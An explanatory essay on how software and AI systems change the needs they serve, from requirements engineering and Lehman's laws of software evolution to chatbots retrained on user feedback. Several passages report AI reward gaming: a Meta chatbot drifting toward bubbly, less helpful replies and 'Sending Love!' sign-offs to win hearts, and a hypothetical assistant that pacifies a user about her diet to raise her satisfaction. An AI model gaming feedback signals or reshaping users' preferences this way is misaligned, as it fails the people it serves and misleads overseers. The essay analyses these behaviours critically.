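# How deployed systems change the needs they were built to serve, and what this means for AI that learns from its users

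## Background: requirements, feedback and four ways that needs change

People build computer systems to meet needs, and those needs then change. Some of the change would have happened anyway, but some happens because of the system. Staff rearrange their day around it, customers start to expect things that nobody used to offer, and the organisation that paid for it ends up wanting something other than what it ordered. This mutual influence between systems and needs is usually called co-evolution. In software engineering, Meir Lehman described it in his account of E-type programs, which carry out a human or social activity and so become part of the world they model. In human-computer interaction, John Carroll and colleagues described it as the task-artifact cycle, in which tasks set requirements for tools and the tools then change the tasks. Both accounts are decades old, but they matter more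 now that some AI systems learn from their users' reactions, because such a system can change the preferences it is supposed to learn.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

A requirement is a condition in the world that people want a system to bring about. A specification is a written description of how the system must behave to bring that condition about. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) holds that a requirement concerns only the environment. He defines a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. His collaborator Zave even says that, for requirements, the environment is all there is.

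*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the example of a zoo that wants to admit everyone who has paid and nobody who hasn't. A small computer controls the turnstile. It can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can send a lock or an unlock signal, but it cannot detect a visitor entering. So "entries never exceed payments" is a valid requirement but can't serve as the computer's specification. To write one, the designer also needs to know that a visitor has to push the barrier before entering and that nobody can push a locked barrier. Given those facts, rules about when to lock and unlock the barrier are enough to meet the requirement.

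Facts of this sort are assumptions about the surroundings, which Easterbrook (2004) calls domain properties in *What are requirements?*. If the program follows the specification and the assumptions are true, the requirement is met. Without the assumptions, even a flawless program doesn't guarantee that the requirement will be met.

In a hypothetical hospital appointment system, the requirement is that a specialist sees every referred patient within six weeks. The specification is that the software books the earliest free slot as soon as a clerk enters a referral, then texts the date to the patient. This satisfies the requirement only under the assumptions that clerks enter referrals promptly, phone numbers are current, and patients who get the text turn up. If a fifth of the numbers are out of date, many patients will never see a specialist. A tester who compared the program with its specification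 would still find no fault, because the software books every slot and sends every text as specified.

Real cases can be much worse, as in Easterbrook's example of a Lufthansa flight that landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. An aircraft should be able to engage reverse thrust only while it is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so in Easterbrook's simplified version the specification relies on pulses from wheel sensors, on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is on the ground and rolling. This plane touched down very lightly on a wet runway. The computer failed to detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the plane overran the runway and caught fire, killing two people. The failure to detect the landing was a major cause of the accident, though not the only one.

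Easterbrook uses the example to distinguish two kinds of checking. Verification means checking that the program meets the specification, and that the specification satisfies the requirement if the assumptions hold. If the documents are precise enough, this is objective, and a machine could do some of it. Validation means checking whether the requirement and the assumptions were right, which always depends on somebody's judgement about the world.

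Jackson and Zave's definition requires the assumptions to hold regardless of what the machine does. This is easy to accept for a steel barrier, but clerks and patients notice the software and respond to it. A designer who knows in advance how people will respond can still satisfy the definition by writing the response into the assumption ("patients who get a reminder the day before usually come"). This does not help if people change what they want.

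### Four changes that look alike

Two years after launch, the hospital commissions a new version of its appointment system, and the manager explains that "the requirements have changed". That could mean at least four things.

A revealed need existed before the system, but people noticed it or could state it only once they used the system. For example, clerks ask for a field showing which patients need an interpreter. An experienced clerk used to remember who these patients were, and nobody thought to mention it until the software booked a consultation without an interpreter and the clinician and patient couldn't understand each other. Easterbrook regards such discoveries as routine, and says that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of many new things for it to do.

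Meanwhile, the government has set a new maximum wait for suspected cancer, and the clinic must report whether it meets that limit. This is an outside change, because it would have happened even if the clinic had kept its paper diary.

The system also changes which patients doctors refer. A family doctor's secretary once had to spend twenty minutes on the phone to get a patient in. Now it takes a few clicks, so doctors send milder cases that they would previously have watched for a month. The clinic now needs a way to sort referrals by urgency, because the effort of phoning no longer filters out the milder cases. This is an induced change, meaning a change in needs, practices or preferences that would not have happened without the system.

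Finally, the booking records include many fake patients who reserve early slots and cancel on the day. Clerks invent them to hold places for emergencies, which they used to do in pencil. This is user adaptation, because the clerks want the same thing as before and have only changed how they use the software. Someone who saw only the records might conclude that patients had become unreliable and try to fix that.

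The boundaries between these kinds of change are not always clear. User adaptation, like induced change, would not have happened without the software, but the underlying want stays the same. Revealed needs are even harder to tell apart from induced change. Easterbrook remarks that most people never realised they needed a camera in their phone until they saw what they could do with one. Sales figures would look the same whether people had always wanted a camera to hand or only came to want one after phones created the habit of photographing everything.

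Requirements engineers have long had a similar classification. *Enduring and volatile requirements* (Sommerville, 2008), which builds on 1993 work by Harker and colleagues, also uses hospital examples. Mutable requirements follow changes in the organisation's environment, such as new funding rules that oblige a hospital to collect different information about treatment. Emergent requirements appear as the customer comes to understand the system during development. Consequential requirements result from introducing the system, which may change how the organisation works and open up new ways of working. These three types correspond fairly well to outside change, revealed need and induced change. User adaptation has no counterpart because no requirement changes in that case. However, the classification sorts changes by cause, which can't be determined from a feature request alone.

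### Comparing with a world without the system

The co-evolution claim is about induced change, so establishing it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system. A long list of changed requirements is not enough, because revealed needs and new laws would also add to the list.

Evaluators of public policy routinely face this problem and call the missing half of the comparison the counterfactual. Frontier Economics' *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation Report* (2024) explains that nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it. The British government's guidance *Quality in policy impact evaluation* describes one method, difference-in-difference, which compares two groups before and after a policy where there is strong evidence that their outcomes used to move in parallel.

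In a made-up example, the clinic with the new software goes from 400 referrals a month to 520, while a similar clinic across the county, still using the phone, goes from 400 to 480. Something other than the software, perhaps an ageing population, seems to account for a rise of 80, so the estimate of the induced change is (520 − 400) − (480 − 400) = 40 referrals a month. The manager who looked only at her own clinic would have estimated 120. The estimate of 40 assumes that the two clinics were following the same trend beforehand and that the second didn't lose patients to the first because of its easier booking.

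The same logic applies to preferences, though they are harder to count than referrals. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) studies the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees. The researchers trained one network to estimate what a user wanted at the start, and another to estimate how the same user's preferences would have developed under a different recommender. They tested the second network using alternative histories they had computed in advance, which nobody has for a real person.

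Without a comparison, it is easy to read too much into a trend. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, much more than they had a year earlier, and remarked that "AI and society have co-evolved". That may be true, but the observation fits other explanations as well as it fits induced change. People may always have wanted a confidant and only now discovered that a chatbot would serve. Human counselling may have become harder to get. Or users who had always talked their troubles over with somebody may have tried the same thing on a tool they already had open for work.

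### How an AI system learns what people want

The appointment system does what its programmers wrote, and if the clinic's needs change, somebody has to rewrite it. A chatbot gets much of its behaviour from training, some of which uses people's reactions.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic recipe with three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can only continue a text, and train it on examples until it answers questions. Next they collect people's judgements of its answers, typically which of two is better, and train a second model to predict those judgements. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes many answers, the second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers rely on judgements because nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer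 good, whereas picking the better of two is comparatively easy.

A feedback signal is whatever a learning system records as evidence of what people want, such as clicks, ratings or continued use. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and can represent either what a person wants or what developers train a system to achieve. The second model in Lambert's recipe, called a reward model, is a reward function that developers have fitted to a feedback signal.

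In Lambert's standard case, a company recruits people to compare answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses feedback from ordinary users of Meta's chatbot, who can hold a finger on a reply to give it a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but at Meta's scale that is plenty. Hearts are also unambiguous, and they correlate with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

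The researchers used a million examples, each containing a stretch of conversation, the chatbot's reply and whether the reply got a heart, to fit a model that estimates the probability of a heart for any reply. Then they trained three versions of the chatbot using this estimate and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They gave the heart estimate no weight in the first version, a little in the second and rather more in the third. When they randomly assigned live users to the three versions, the second drew 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third drew 28% more.

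So the method works, at least for getting hearts. But the replies also became more "positive and bubbly", helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and when training pushed too hard for hearts, the chatbot began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye is an easy way to get one. This is the same problem the hospital had. The heart score serves as the specification, and the assumption about the surroundings is that people give hearts to replies that served them well. Unlike an assumption about the mechanics of a turnstile, this one gets weaker as the machine gets better at meeting the specification.

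Feedback can come from what users write as well as from the buttons they click. A rubric in *WildReward* (2026) scores an answer from 1 to 5 based on the user's next message. "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" earns a 4. "Okay, next question" is neutral, and in neutral cases the scorer may raise or lower the score based on the quality of the answer. The score may therefore partly reflect the scorer's opinion rather than the user's.

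Training continues after release. OpenAI made five major updates to one ChatGPT model in its first year, and for the April 2025 update it added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jacob Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, releases a version of its coding model, turns users' responses into rewards, retrains, tests and releases again, as often as every five hours. For its code-completion model, Cursor had earlier cut the time needed to release a version and collect the next batch of data to between an hour and a half and two hours.

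Retraining creates a feedback loop, because the reactions that shape the next version come from people who have been using the current one and may have picked up habits and expectations from it. A chatbot with memory can create a similar loop for a single user without retraining. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, argue that a user in their five hundredth conversation is responding to a different chatbot from the one in their tenth, and that the user has partly shaped it. This is a conceptual framework rather than a finding, but the mechanism is easy to understand.

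### Checking against a moving target

To check whether the turnstile does its job, the zoo can count coins and visitors. To check whether an AI system pursues what people want, somebody needs a reference standard, a statement of what people want against which to hold the system's behaviour or goals. Reinforcement learning grew up around problems where this stays fixed, so that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Human preferences, as Lambert notes, drift constantly. Drift alone would be a nuisance that fresh surveys could handle. The trouble comes when the system is one of the things that moves them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to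 maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turns out to achieve that more reliably than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. (This Carroll is Micah, not the John Carroll of the task-artifact cycle.)

The assistant passes if it is judged by what Alice says at the end, but fails if it is judged by her original request. Whether her past, present or future preferences should count is a separate question, but the kind of change already matters to the checker. If Alice had discovered through the assistant that she never cared much about her diet, or if her doctor had told her to stop worrying, it would be reasonable to update the reference standard. If she still wanted to eat well and had only changed how she used the assistant, the standard should stay the same. An induced change is harder to handle, because a checker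 who updates the standard every time the system shifts its users' wants will pass a system for having changed the people it was meant to serve, while a checker who never updates it will hold Alice to a wish she may have had good reason to drop.

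## Lehman's argument that software in use changes its own requirements

Even software that doesn't learn can change the needs it serves. Meir Lehman encountered this problem at IBM, which asked him in 1968 to investigate how its programmers worked. Godfrey and German recount in *On the Evolution of Lehman's Laws* that the programmers were becoming more productive by their own measures, such as lines of code per day, while productivity over the lifetime of the product had probably fallen.

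In *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, Lehman and his collaborator Juan Ramil cite estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of the resources an organisation puts into a system go in after its first release. Software doesn't wear out the way a lorry does, but Lehman argued that it needs this work because the world changes around it, partly because of the program itself. "The moment you install that program, the environment changes," he said.

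### Three types of program

In 1980 Lehman sorted programs into three types according to how people decide whether a program is acceptable.

An S-type program is acceptable if it mathematically satisfies a formal specification. *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (Expressions of Change, 2017) gives the example of finding the lowest common multiple of two integers. The answer for 4 and 6 is 12, regardless of how people use it. A programmer may make the program faster or tidier but may not change its answer for any input. A customer who wants different answers needs a new specification and, in Lehman's terms, a new program.

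A P-type program tackles a problem that people can state exactly but solve only approximately. In chess, for example, the rules are complete, and a program could in principle play perfectly by working through every possible continuation and picking the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer can search that many continuations, so programmers use shortcuts, and people judge the program by how well it plays. Lehman later tended to treat P-type programs as a case of one of the other two types.

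E-type programs, which carry out a human or social activity, include operating systems and programs for stock control and share trading. Lehman later widened the definition to any program that addresses a real-world problem. He thought such a program contains, at least conceptually, "elements that model itself, the consequences of its execution". The quotation appears in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a commentary with the same title as his paper.

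Share trading is a fairly clear example. The designer of a trading program needs some description of how prices respond to orders. Once the program is trading, its own orders also affect prices, so an accurate description of the market would have to include the program. A designer who overlooks this is implicitly assuming that the program has no effect on prices. The designers of the hospital's appointment system made a similar assumption when they planned for the number of referrals that came in by phone, as if easier booking would add none.

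The same code can fall under different types in different settings. Suppose a bus company uses the lowest-common-multiple program to work out when two routes will meet, finds that passengers now rely on the connection, and decides to hold one bus for the other. The program is still correct, but the company no longer wants its answer. Lehman and Ramil note more generally in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (2001) that S-type components acquire E-type characteristics once they run inside a live system.

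### The argument step by step

*A Never-Ending Story* (2025) credits the software engineer Berry with bluntly stating the conclusion that E-type software, as a feedback system, ends up changing its own requirements. The steps of the argument come from Lehman's papers, though he never numbers them like this.

1. Installing and using an E-type program changes the activity it supports and the surroundings in which people carry out that activity.
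2. The program rests on assumptions about the activity and its surroundings.
3. Some of the changes make some of those assumptions false.
4. The program then serves people less well, and they ask for something different.

The hospital went through all four when easier booking brought in milder cases. Its software assigned slots in order of arrival, on the unstated assumption that everyone referred was ill enough for this to be fair. The milder cases made that assumption false, so the clinic asked for a way to sort patients by urgency.

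Lehman's reason for the second step is that a program is finite and the world isn't. Designers in effect assume that whatever they leave out doesn't matter, so Lehman and Ramil conclude that every E-type system embodies an infinite set of assumptions. Jackson and Zave required these assumptions to hold whatever the machine does, but on Lehman's argument, a designer of E-type software can't count on that.

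### The eight laws

Lehman published the first three of his laws of software evolution in 1974 and had expanded them to eight by 1996, when he restated them in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*.

| Law | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| 1. Continuing change | People must keep adapting an E-type program that is in use, or it becomes steadily less satisfactory. |
| 2. Increasing complexity | A program becomes more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent this. |
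| 3. Self regulation | The process of changing a program regulates itself, and measures of the process and the product are close to normally distributed. |
| 4. Conservation of organisational stability | The average effective rate of work on a program stays the same throughout its life. |
| 5. Conservation of familiarity | The content of successive releases stays statistically constant. |
| 6. Continuing growth | Developers must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied. |
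| 7. Declining quality | Users will see an E-type program as getting worse unless developers rigorously maintain it and adapt it to changing surroundings. |
| 8. Feedback system | The processes that produce E-type programs are feedback systems with many loops and levels, and people who want to improve them must treat them as such. |

The law of increasing complexity and the three laws after it mostly concern the organisation doing the programming, and they have had a mixed reception. For instance, *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) reports open-source data that mostly disagree with the law of self regulation. Complexity still affects users indirectly, by making them wait longer for what they asked for. The number of possible connections between a program's parts grows with the square of the number of parts, so a system twice the size has about four times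 as many places where a change could go wrong.

Lehman attributes his law of continuing change to a growing mismatch between the program and the setting where people use it. He says that developing, installing and operating the software causes the mismatch "in part", but doesn't estimate how large a part. Five years later, Lehman and Ramil begin their discussion of the law with changes from outside, then add that users gain experience, expectations shift and new opportunities turn up.

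The law would therefore hold even if every change in needs came from new legislation or competitors. Evidence that neglected programs become unsatisfactory supports the law, but it doesn't show that any program changed anyone's needs.

**Continuing growth** looks like the same law as continuing change, as Lehman acknowledges, but he distinguishes the two. Continuing change is about assumptions that have become false, while continuing growth is about things the designers left out at the start because of limits on budget, delivery dates, technology or their understanding of the work. He adds in a footnote that he lists these limits in the order organisations worry about them, not in order of importance.

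Suppose the hospital had wanted its system to offer cancelled slots to other patients, but dropped the feature to save money. A clerk now phones other patients whenever somebody cancels. The phoning is more irritating now that everything around it is automatic, even though nothing about the clinic has changed and no assumption has failed. Eventually the clinic pays for the feature. Belady and Lehman's early account of large programs, reproduced in *Belady Lehman data*, describes the same process. People computerised one task, noticed others that were suitable, and had to carry results from one program to the next until somebody connected the programs.

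Lehman and Ramil concede that in practice it may be hard to assign a piece of work to one law or the other. Programmers hardly need the distinction, because the recommendations overlap. But it is important to the claim that software changes its own requirements, because a feature the customer wanted from the beginning is not evidence for that claim.

**Declining quality.** The program may run exactly as it did on its first day and still seem worse. Lehman says this happens because false assumptions build up and because "familiarity breeds contempt". Over time, users become more perceptive and expect more, alternative products appear, and the criteria of satisfaction change. He holds that quality must ultimately relate to user satisfaction, so by his account quality falls as those criteria rise.

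Of the eight laws, declining quality comes closest to a claim about preferences, but it has the least evidence. Lehman and Ramil report that release data from their industrial partners were broadly consistent with six of the laws but neither supported nor contradicted this one. By then they had also changed the explanation, attributing the decline mainly to growing complexity inside the program. Under that explanation, quality could decline even if users' standards stayed the same.

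Lehman saw software development as a feedback system. Users ask for new functions, which creates pressure to grow, while managers see delays and faults and hold the changes back. He thought these forces together shaped a system's history more than any single decision did. Lehman and Ramil distinguish short loops among experts inside the development team from long ones that pass through users and the business. They believe the long loops, though slow, are mainly responsible for the pattern of releases. In both kinds of loop, people have to interpret the information, which takes time.

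### The uncertainty principle

In the late 1980s Lehman also concluded that nobody can be certain what effects an E-type program will have in the real world, or say precisely where the uncertainty lies. He called this the principle of software uncertainty. Such a program depends on an unlimited number of assumptions, most of which its designers never wrote down, and any of them may become false. A long record of good service doesn't remove the uncertainty, and neither does a formal proof, which shows only that the program matches its specification.

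Lehman and Ramil give good examples of hidden assumptions. Programmers stored years as two digits. The designers of an air traffic control system may limit it to one region. The people who set up control software for a particle accelerator ignored the Moon's gravitational pull. The software didn't cause the turn of the century or the Moon's pull, so only the regional limit could plausibly fail because of the system itself, if it worked so well that neighbouring regions wanted to join.

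The derivation of the uncertainty principle also doesn't depend on what changes the world. In *An Approach to a Theory of Software Evolution*, Lehman and Ramil start from a specification that covers some properties of the world and treats the rest as irrelevant. They add that the world will change sooner or later, and infer that a property treated as irrelevant may then start to matter. The principle can therefore be true of a program that has no effect on anybody's needs, so it doesn't support the first step of the argument.

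### Which steps could fail

The second step is close to true by definition. Any finite description leaves things out, so if every omission counts as an assumption, there will be many assumptions. Most of them make no practical difference, such as the appointment system's assumption that the clinic's carpet is undamaged.

The first step is trivially true in a weak sense, because a clerk who types instead of phoning is doing something different. But it could be false in the stronger sense that the conclusion depends on. A program might copy a paper form so closely that nothing but the paper changes, or staff might fill in the electronic version at the end of the day to please their manager and otherwise work as before.

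The third step is the most open to challenge from evidence. An activity can change without affecting any of the program's assumptions that matter, and the change can even make an assumption truer. The hospital's software relied on clerks to enter referrals promptly, and if clerks learn that late entries bring angry phone calls, they will enter them sooner. Either programmers or users can adapt to reduce a mismatch between people and a program, but Lehman studied the programmers and says much less about the users. As for the fourth step, people put up with a lot of bad software, especially when they have no alternative.

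The argument also risks being circular. Lehman and Ramil describe E-type programs as intrinsically evolutionary, and say this is what the E stands for. If a critic found a payroll program that nobody had changed in twenty years and that still satisfied its users, a defender could reply that it had never been E-type. To rule this out, somebody has to classify the program by what it does before looking at its history. Lehman and Ramil acknowledge that the definitions need to be more precise.

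### What kinds of change Lehman had in mind

Expressions of Change finds that the 1980 paper describes three pressures on E-type programs. First, formulating the problem takes opinion and judgement, and use shows where the judgement was wrong. Second, the program affects the habits, capabilities and expectations of its users and others. Third, the world may change independently of the program. These correspond to revealed need, induced change and outside change. Lehman and Ramil also separate outside change from the other two in their diagram of the feedback loop, where "exogenous change" enters from outside.

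Lehman's argument does not treat user adaptation separately, though it mentions it in passing. Lehman and Ramil observe that users who need a missing function will first get it from separate software. These users still want the same thing and have worked around its absence. A feature that everybody wanted and nobody paid for fits none of the four kinds, because no need has changed or been discovered.

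Rising standards are harder to classify as external or induced. The change is external if a competitor's faster product makes users impatient, but induced if months of instant booking make a two-minute wait feel intolerable. Or perhaps patients always hated waiting and never supposed that a hospital could do anything about it. As with camera phones, it is also unclear whether the need was new in an example from Godfrey and German, virtual machines. Developers built these so that one computer could run programs written for several operating systems, and people now also use them to study malicious software and reproduce scientific experiments.

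Whether a change counts as induced by software or as an outside change can also depend on which organisation is studied. Lehman and Ramil expect organisations to link their systems with those of customers and suppliers until each can change only as fast as the others can accommodate. A change induced by one organisation's software then reaches the others as an outside change, so a study of any single organisation will miscount the changes that software induces.

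### The dispute over the word "law"

Lehman used the language of physics early on. *A model of large program development* (1976), which he wrote with Belady, compares a maintenance project to a self-regulating organism that obeys "its own specific conservation laws". Critics objected almost at once. Some said that regularities in how people behave aren't laws, since people can learn to behave differently. Others suspected that Lehman had described only IBM, OS/360 (the IBM operating system he had studied), or the programming methods of the 1970s. In 1982 Lawrence complained that the data failed statistical tests.

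Lehman replied to the first group that the laws reflect organisational and psychological forces outside software engineering, so software engineers have to accept them as given. Lehman and Ramil later compared the laws with supply and demand, which also consist of human choices and also persist when people try to suppress them. This is a fair answer to the claim that human conduct can't be lawlike, but it doesn't show that Lehman's laws are as robust as supply and demand. A manager can also change the organisation, and so has less reason than a programmer to take the laws as given.

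Lehman replied to Lawrence that he had never claimed to derive the laws from statistical models, and could not have done so with about five systems and at best some twenty data points. He called the laws an emerging theory that drew on many inputs, and admitted that "a strong intuition" had played a part in the choice of the word "law". The defence works because the data are too thin to refute the laws, but they are also too thin to establish them. A reader commenting below *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* is harsher, arguing that Lehman stated so many laws, and reworded them so often, that something was bound to seem true. According to Godfrey and German, Lehman and his co-authors later clarified that they meant "law" as social scientists use it, not as an exact relationship between measurements. On that reading, continuing change is a well-argued expectation about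 most software in use, and the cause of the change in any given case remains to be found.

### When no maintenance team stands in the loop

A chatbot that people consult about their health or marriage carries out a human activity, so it is E-type by Lehman's definition. It remains E-type when retrained on users' reactions. But developers judge the training procedure more like an S-type program. They can check whether it raised the score they specified, as it did with hearts on Meta's chatbot, without learning whether the replies served anyone better.

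In Lehman's loops, a complaint passes through support staff, managers and programmers before anything changes. This is slow and loses some of the message, but any of those people can ask what the complaint means. A maintainer puzzled by the hospital's cancelled bookings can visit the clinic and find out about the invented patients. An automatic update is based only on the booking records.

Developers still choose the feedback signal, decide how much weight to give it and test new versions before release, but a person no longer reads each request and decides whether it deserves a change. In return, the system can keep up with its users far better, since a retraining cycle as short as Cursor's leaves little time for a mismatch to build up. A system that adapts this quickly might escape much of the decline that Lehman predicted.

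A system that learns from its users might also escape this in a way Lehman didn't consider. He treats user satisfaction as the final test of quality. With conventional software, a gap between what people want and what they get closes when programmers change the program or people put up with it. A system trained to raise satisfaction can also close the gap by making people easier to satisfy. Alice's assistant did this with her diet, and under Lehman's laws of continuing change and declining quality it would count as a very well maintained program.

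Some recent systems change themselves without retraining. *Loosely-Structured Software* (2026) covers groups of AI agents that edit their own stored files as they work, so running the program also changes it. It lists three ways this can go wrong: the system may change too slowly, too often, or in a direction nobody intended. The last is hard to catch when there are no releases to review.

Developers who build on another company's model can lose control of the timing as well. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), people who make programming agents described performance changing when they hadn't touched their own code, prompts or tools, because the provider had updated the model. Workarounds for the old model's weaknesses then became useless or got in the way. For these teams, the update was an outside change, whatever the provider's reason for making it.

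Lehman and Ramil had recommended that developers write down their assumptions and review them regularly. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. Whenever something fails, the system keeps a "lesson" that links the failure to a fix. Each lesson has an owner, a stated scope, tests of whether the fix still works, and conditions that trigger a review. This would bring people back into deciding what a failure meant. The obstacle is the workload, because agents can produce candidate lessons faster than people can check them. Builders of rule-based expert systems had a similar problem when they tried to keep experts' knowledge as explicit rules, which became inconsistent and expensive to maintain.

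## What software release histories and change records show

Programmers number their releases, keep old versions and log each change, so researchers have been testing Lehman's laws on real programs for more than forty years. The tests consistently show that programs in use keep changing. They show much less about why, because nearly all of them measure code, while Lehman's explanation also depends on what users do.

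### The OS/360 curve and its critics

Lehman's first evidence was a graph of the number of modules (separate pieces of code) in successive releases of OS/360. In the version he reproduced in 1996, the line rises with a ripple because growth speeds up and slows down between releases. He took the ripple as a sign of negative feedback, in which fast growth causes problems that then slow growth. The system grew far more than usual between releases 19 and 20, and its size changed erratically afterwards. He attributed this to too much positive feedback. Because he explained both the steady and the erratic periods by feedback, it is hard to think of a curve that would have contradicted his explanation.

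A ripple is weak evidence of self-regulation. Even if each release's growth were random and independent of the last, a smaller increase would usually follow an unusually large one, because most increases are smaller. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) reports that Lawrence tested operating systems and batch-processing systems in 1982, using data covering three to nine years, and found that net growth in modules was statistically random. Lehman answered that he had never claimed to derive the laws statistically. That is a fair account of where they came from, but it doesn't make the ripple better evidence of self-regulation.

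Lehman had also looked at a few other systems. Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, notes that one early paper gives only their ages (three to ten years) and their numbers of releases (ten to over fifty).

Later accounts disagree about which laws survived Lawrence's tests. Neamtiu and his co-authors say Lawrence found little support for any law beyond the first, continuing change. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), a review of four decades of research, reports that continuing change and increasing complexity both held up.

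### Growth that should have slowed down

Lehman expected growth to slow, because a more complex program takes more effort to change. In the 1990s Turski turned this into a formula:

S(n) = S(n−1) + E / S(n−1)²

Here S(n) is the number of modules in release n, and E is the effort that went into that release. If E stays at 50,000 (the units don't matter), a program of 100 modules gains 5 in its next release, while a program of 200 modules gains only 1.25. Over many releases, size grows roughly as the cube root of the release number, so doubling the size takes about eight times as many releases.

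Godfrey and Tu examined 96 releases of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from 1994 to 2000. The kernel grew from about 200,000 lines of code to more than two million, and its size rose with the square of time. Lehman called this growth an anomaly and objected to the measurements. He had argued earlier that the number of lines a programmer writes for a given function depends largely on taste and habit. His own studies mostly counted modules instead of lines, and used release numbers instead of dates.

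Whether a study measures growth against dates or release numbers can determine whether it finds a slowdown. Suppose a program gains 1,000 lines every month, and its developers switch from half-yearly releases to monthly ones. Growth per month stays constant, but growth per release drops from 6,000 lines to 1,000, which looks like the slowdown Lehman predicted. Whether size is measured in lines or modules seems to matter less. Herraiz and colleagues cite several comparisons, some covering thousands of programs, in which the two measures proved comparable. They also point out that neither the laws nor Lehman's other publications specify how to measure anything.

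Israeli and Feitelson re-examined Linux's growth in 2010. They found that it accelerated until version 2.5 and was linear from then on, a change that coincided with a new way of organising releases. They also found that the earlier curve, viewed in finer detail, was a series of straight segments.

The growth of other programs has accelerated too. In 1988 Pirzada compared three families of the UNIX operating system, and only the commercial family's growth slowed as the laws predict. The research versions grew fast, and the academic versions grew faster and faster. Koch later fitted growth curves to 8,621 projects on SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and alter), and found that growth was accelerating in about 40%. The slowdown may therefore be more typical of software built by commercial companies than of software in general.

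### Tests on larger collections of code

Neamtiu and his co-authors tested all eight laws on nine open-source programs, including the database SQLite and the file-sharing server Samba. They analysed 705 official releases spanning a combined 108 years. Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for every program.

Whether the law of increasing complexity holds depends on whether a program counts as more complex just for being bigger. One measure of complexity was coupling, the extent to which modules share data and so depend on each other. Total coupling rose in all nine programs, but coupling per possible pair of modules fell in eight of them.

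*Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2013) covers a longer period for a single program, glibc, a library of basic functions that other programs on Linux rely on. It uses the library's log of commits (recorded batches of changes) from 1991 to 2011. The library grew by about 1,400 lines of code a month until 1994, and then by about 7,500 a month until 2005. After that it stayed at a little over a million lines, though developers kept fixing faults and adapting it to new hardware. Complexity, measured by the length of a typical file, rose until about 1998 and then levelled off. The researchers couldn't tell whether this broke the law of increasing complexity or showed developers working to keep complexity down, which the law allows for.

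The 2025 paper *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* measures entropy in 95 Java projects. Entropy is higher when code uses many different words about equally often. Total entropy rose over the life of 94 projects, and the paper presents this as evidence of increasing complexity, though only about a fifth of the projects also showed a lasting rise per file. Growth was uneven. A project's entropy might barely change over 200 commits, but at another point double within 50 commits and then drop by 10 to 50%.

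In this study, the swings counted as evidence against self-regulation. Neamtiu and his co-authors had tested the same law by checking whether programs ever shrank between releases, reasoning that a self-regulating process makes small corrections in both directions. They therefore counted a drop in size as support for the law, although it was part of the evidence against the law in the other study.

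| Law | Godfrey and Tu (Linux) | Israeli and Feitelson (Linux) | Neamtiu and colleagues (nine programs) | Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues (glibc) | *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (95 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Increasing complexity | Failed | Failed | Depends on measure | Held to about 1998, then unclear | Held |
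| Self regulation | Failed | Partly held | Held for most | Untested | Failed |
| Conservation of organisational stability | Failed | Held | Failed | Roughly held | Failed |
| Conservation of familiarity | Failed | Held for minor releases only | Failed | Depends on definition | Untested |
| Continuing growth | Held | Held | Held | Held until 2005 | Untested |
| Declining quality | Untested | Failed | Failed | Untested | Untested |
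| Feedback system | Untested | Assumed | Depends on measure | Untested | Untested |

### Why a growing program is poor evidence about its users

Lehman's law of continuing change passed every test, but the tests were hard to fail. Neamtiu and colleagues chose only programs under active maintenance, then tested whether the average number of changes differed from zero. The 95 Java projects were all active too. The law holds that a program in use must change or become less satisfactory, so testing it would require finding programs that developers had left unchanged and asking users whether they had become less satisfied with them.

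Glibc after 2005 comes closest to such a case. It went six years without growth, yet almost all Linux distributions still included it. If developers must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied, the library should have lost some of its users. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues suggest that it was becoming less suited to new situations and would eventually satisfy fewer users. But when they discuss continuing change, they treat its wide use as a reason to think it was not becoming less satisfactory. Line counts can't settle this, because a library can gain functions without getting longer.

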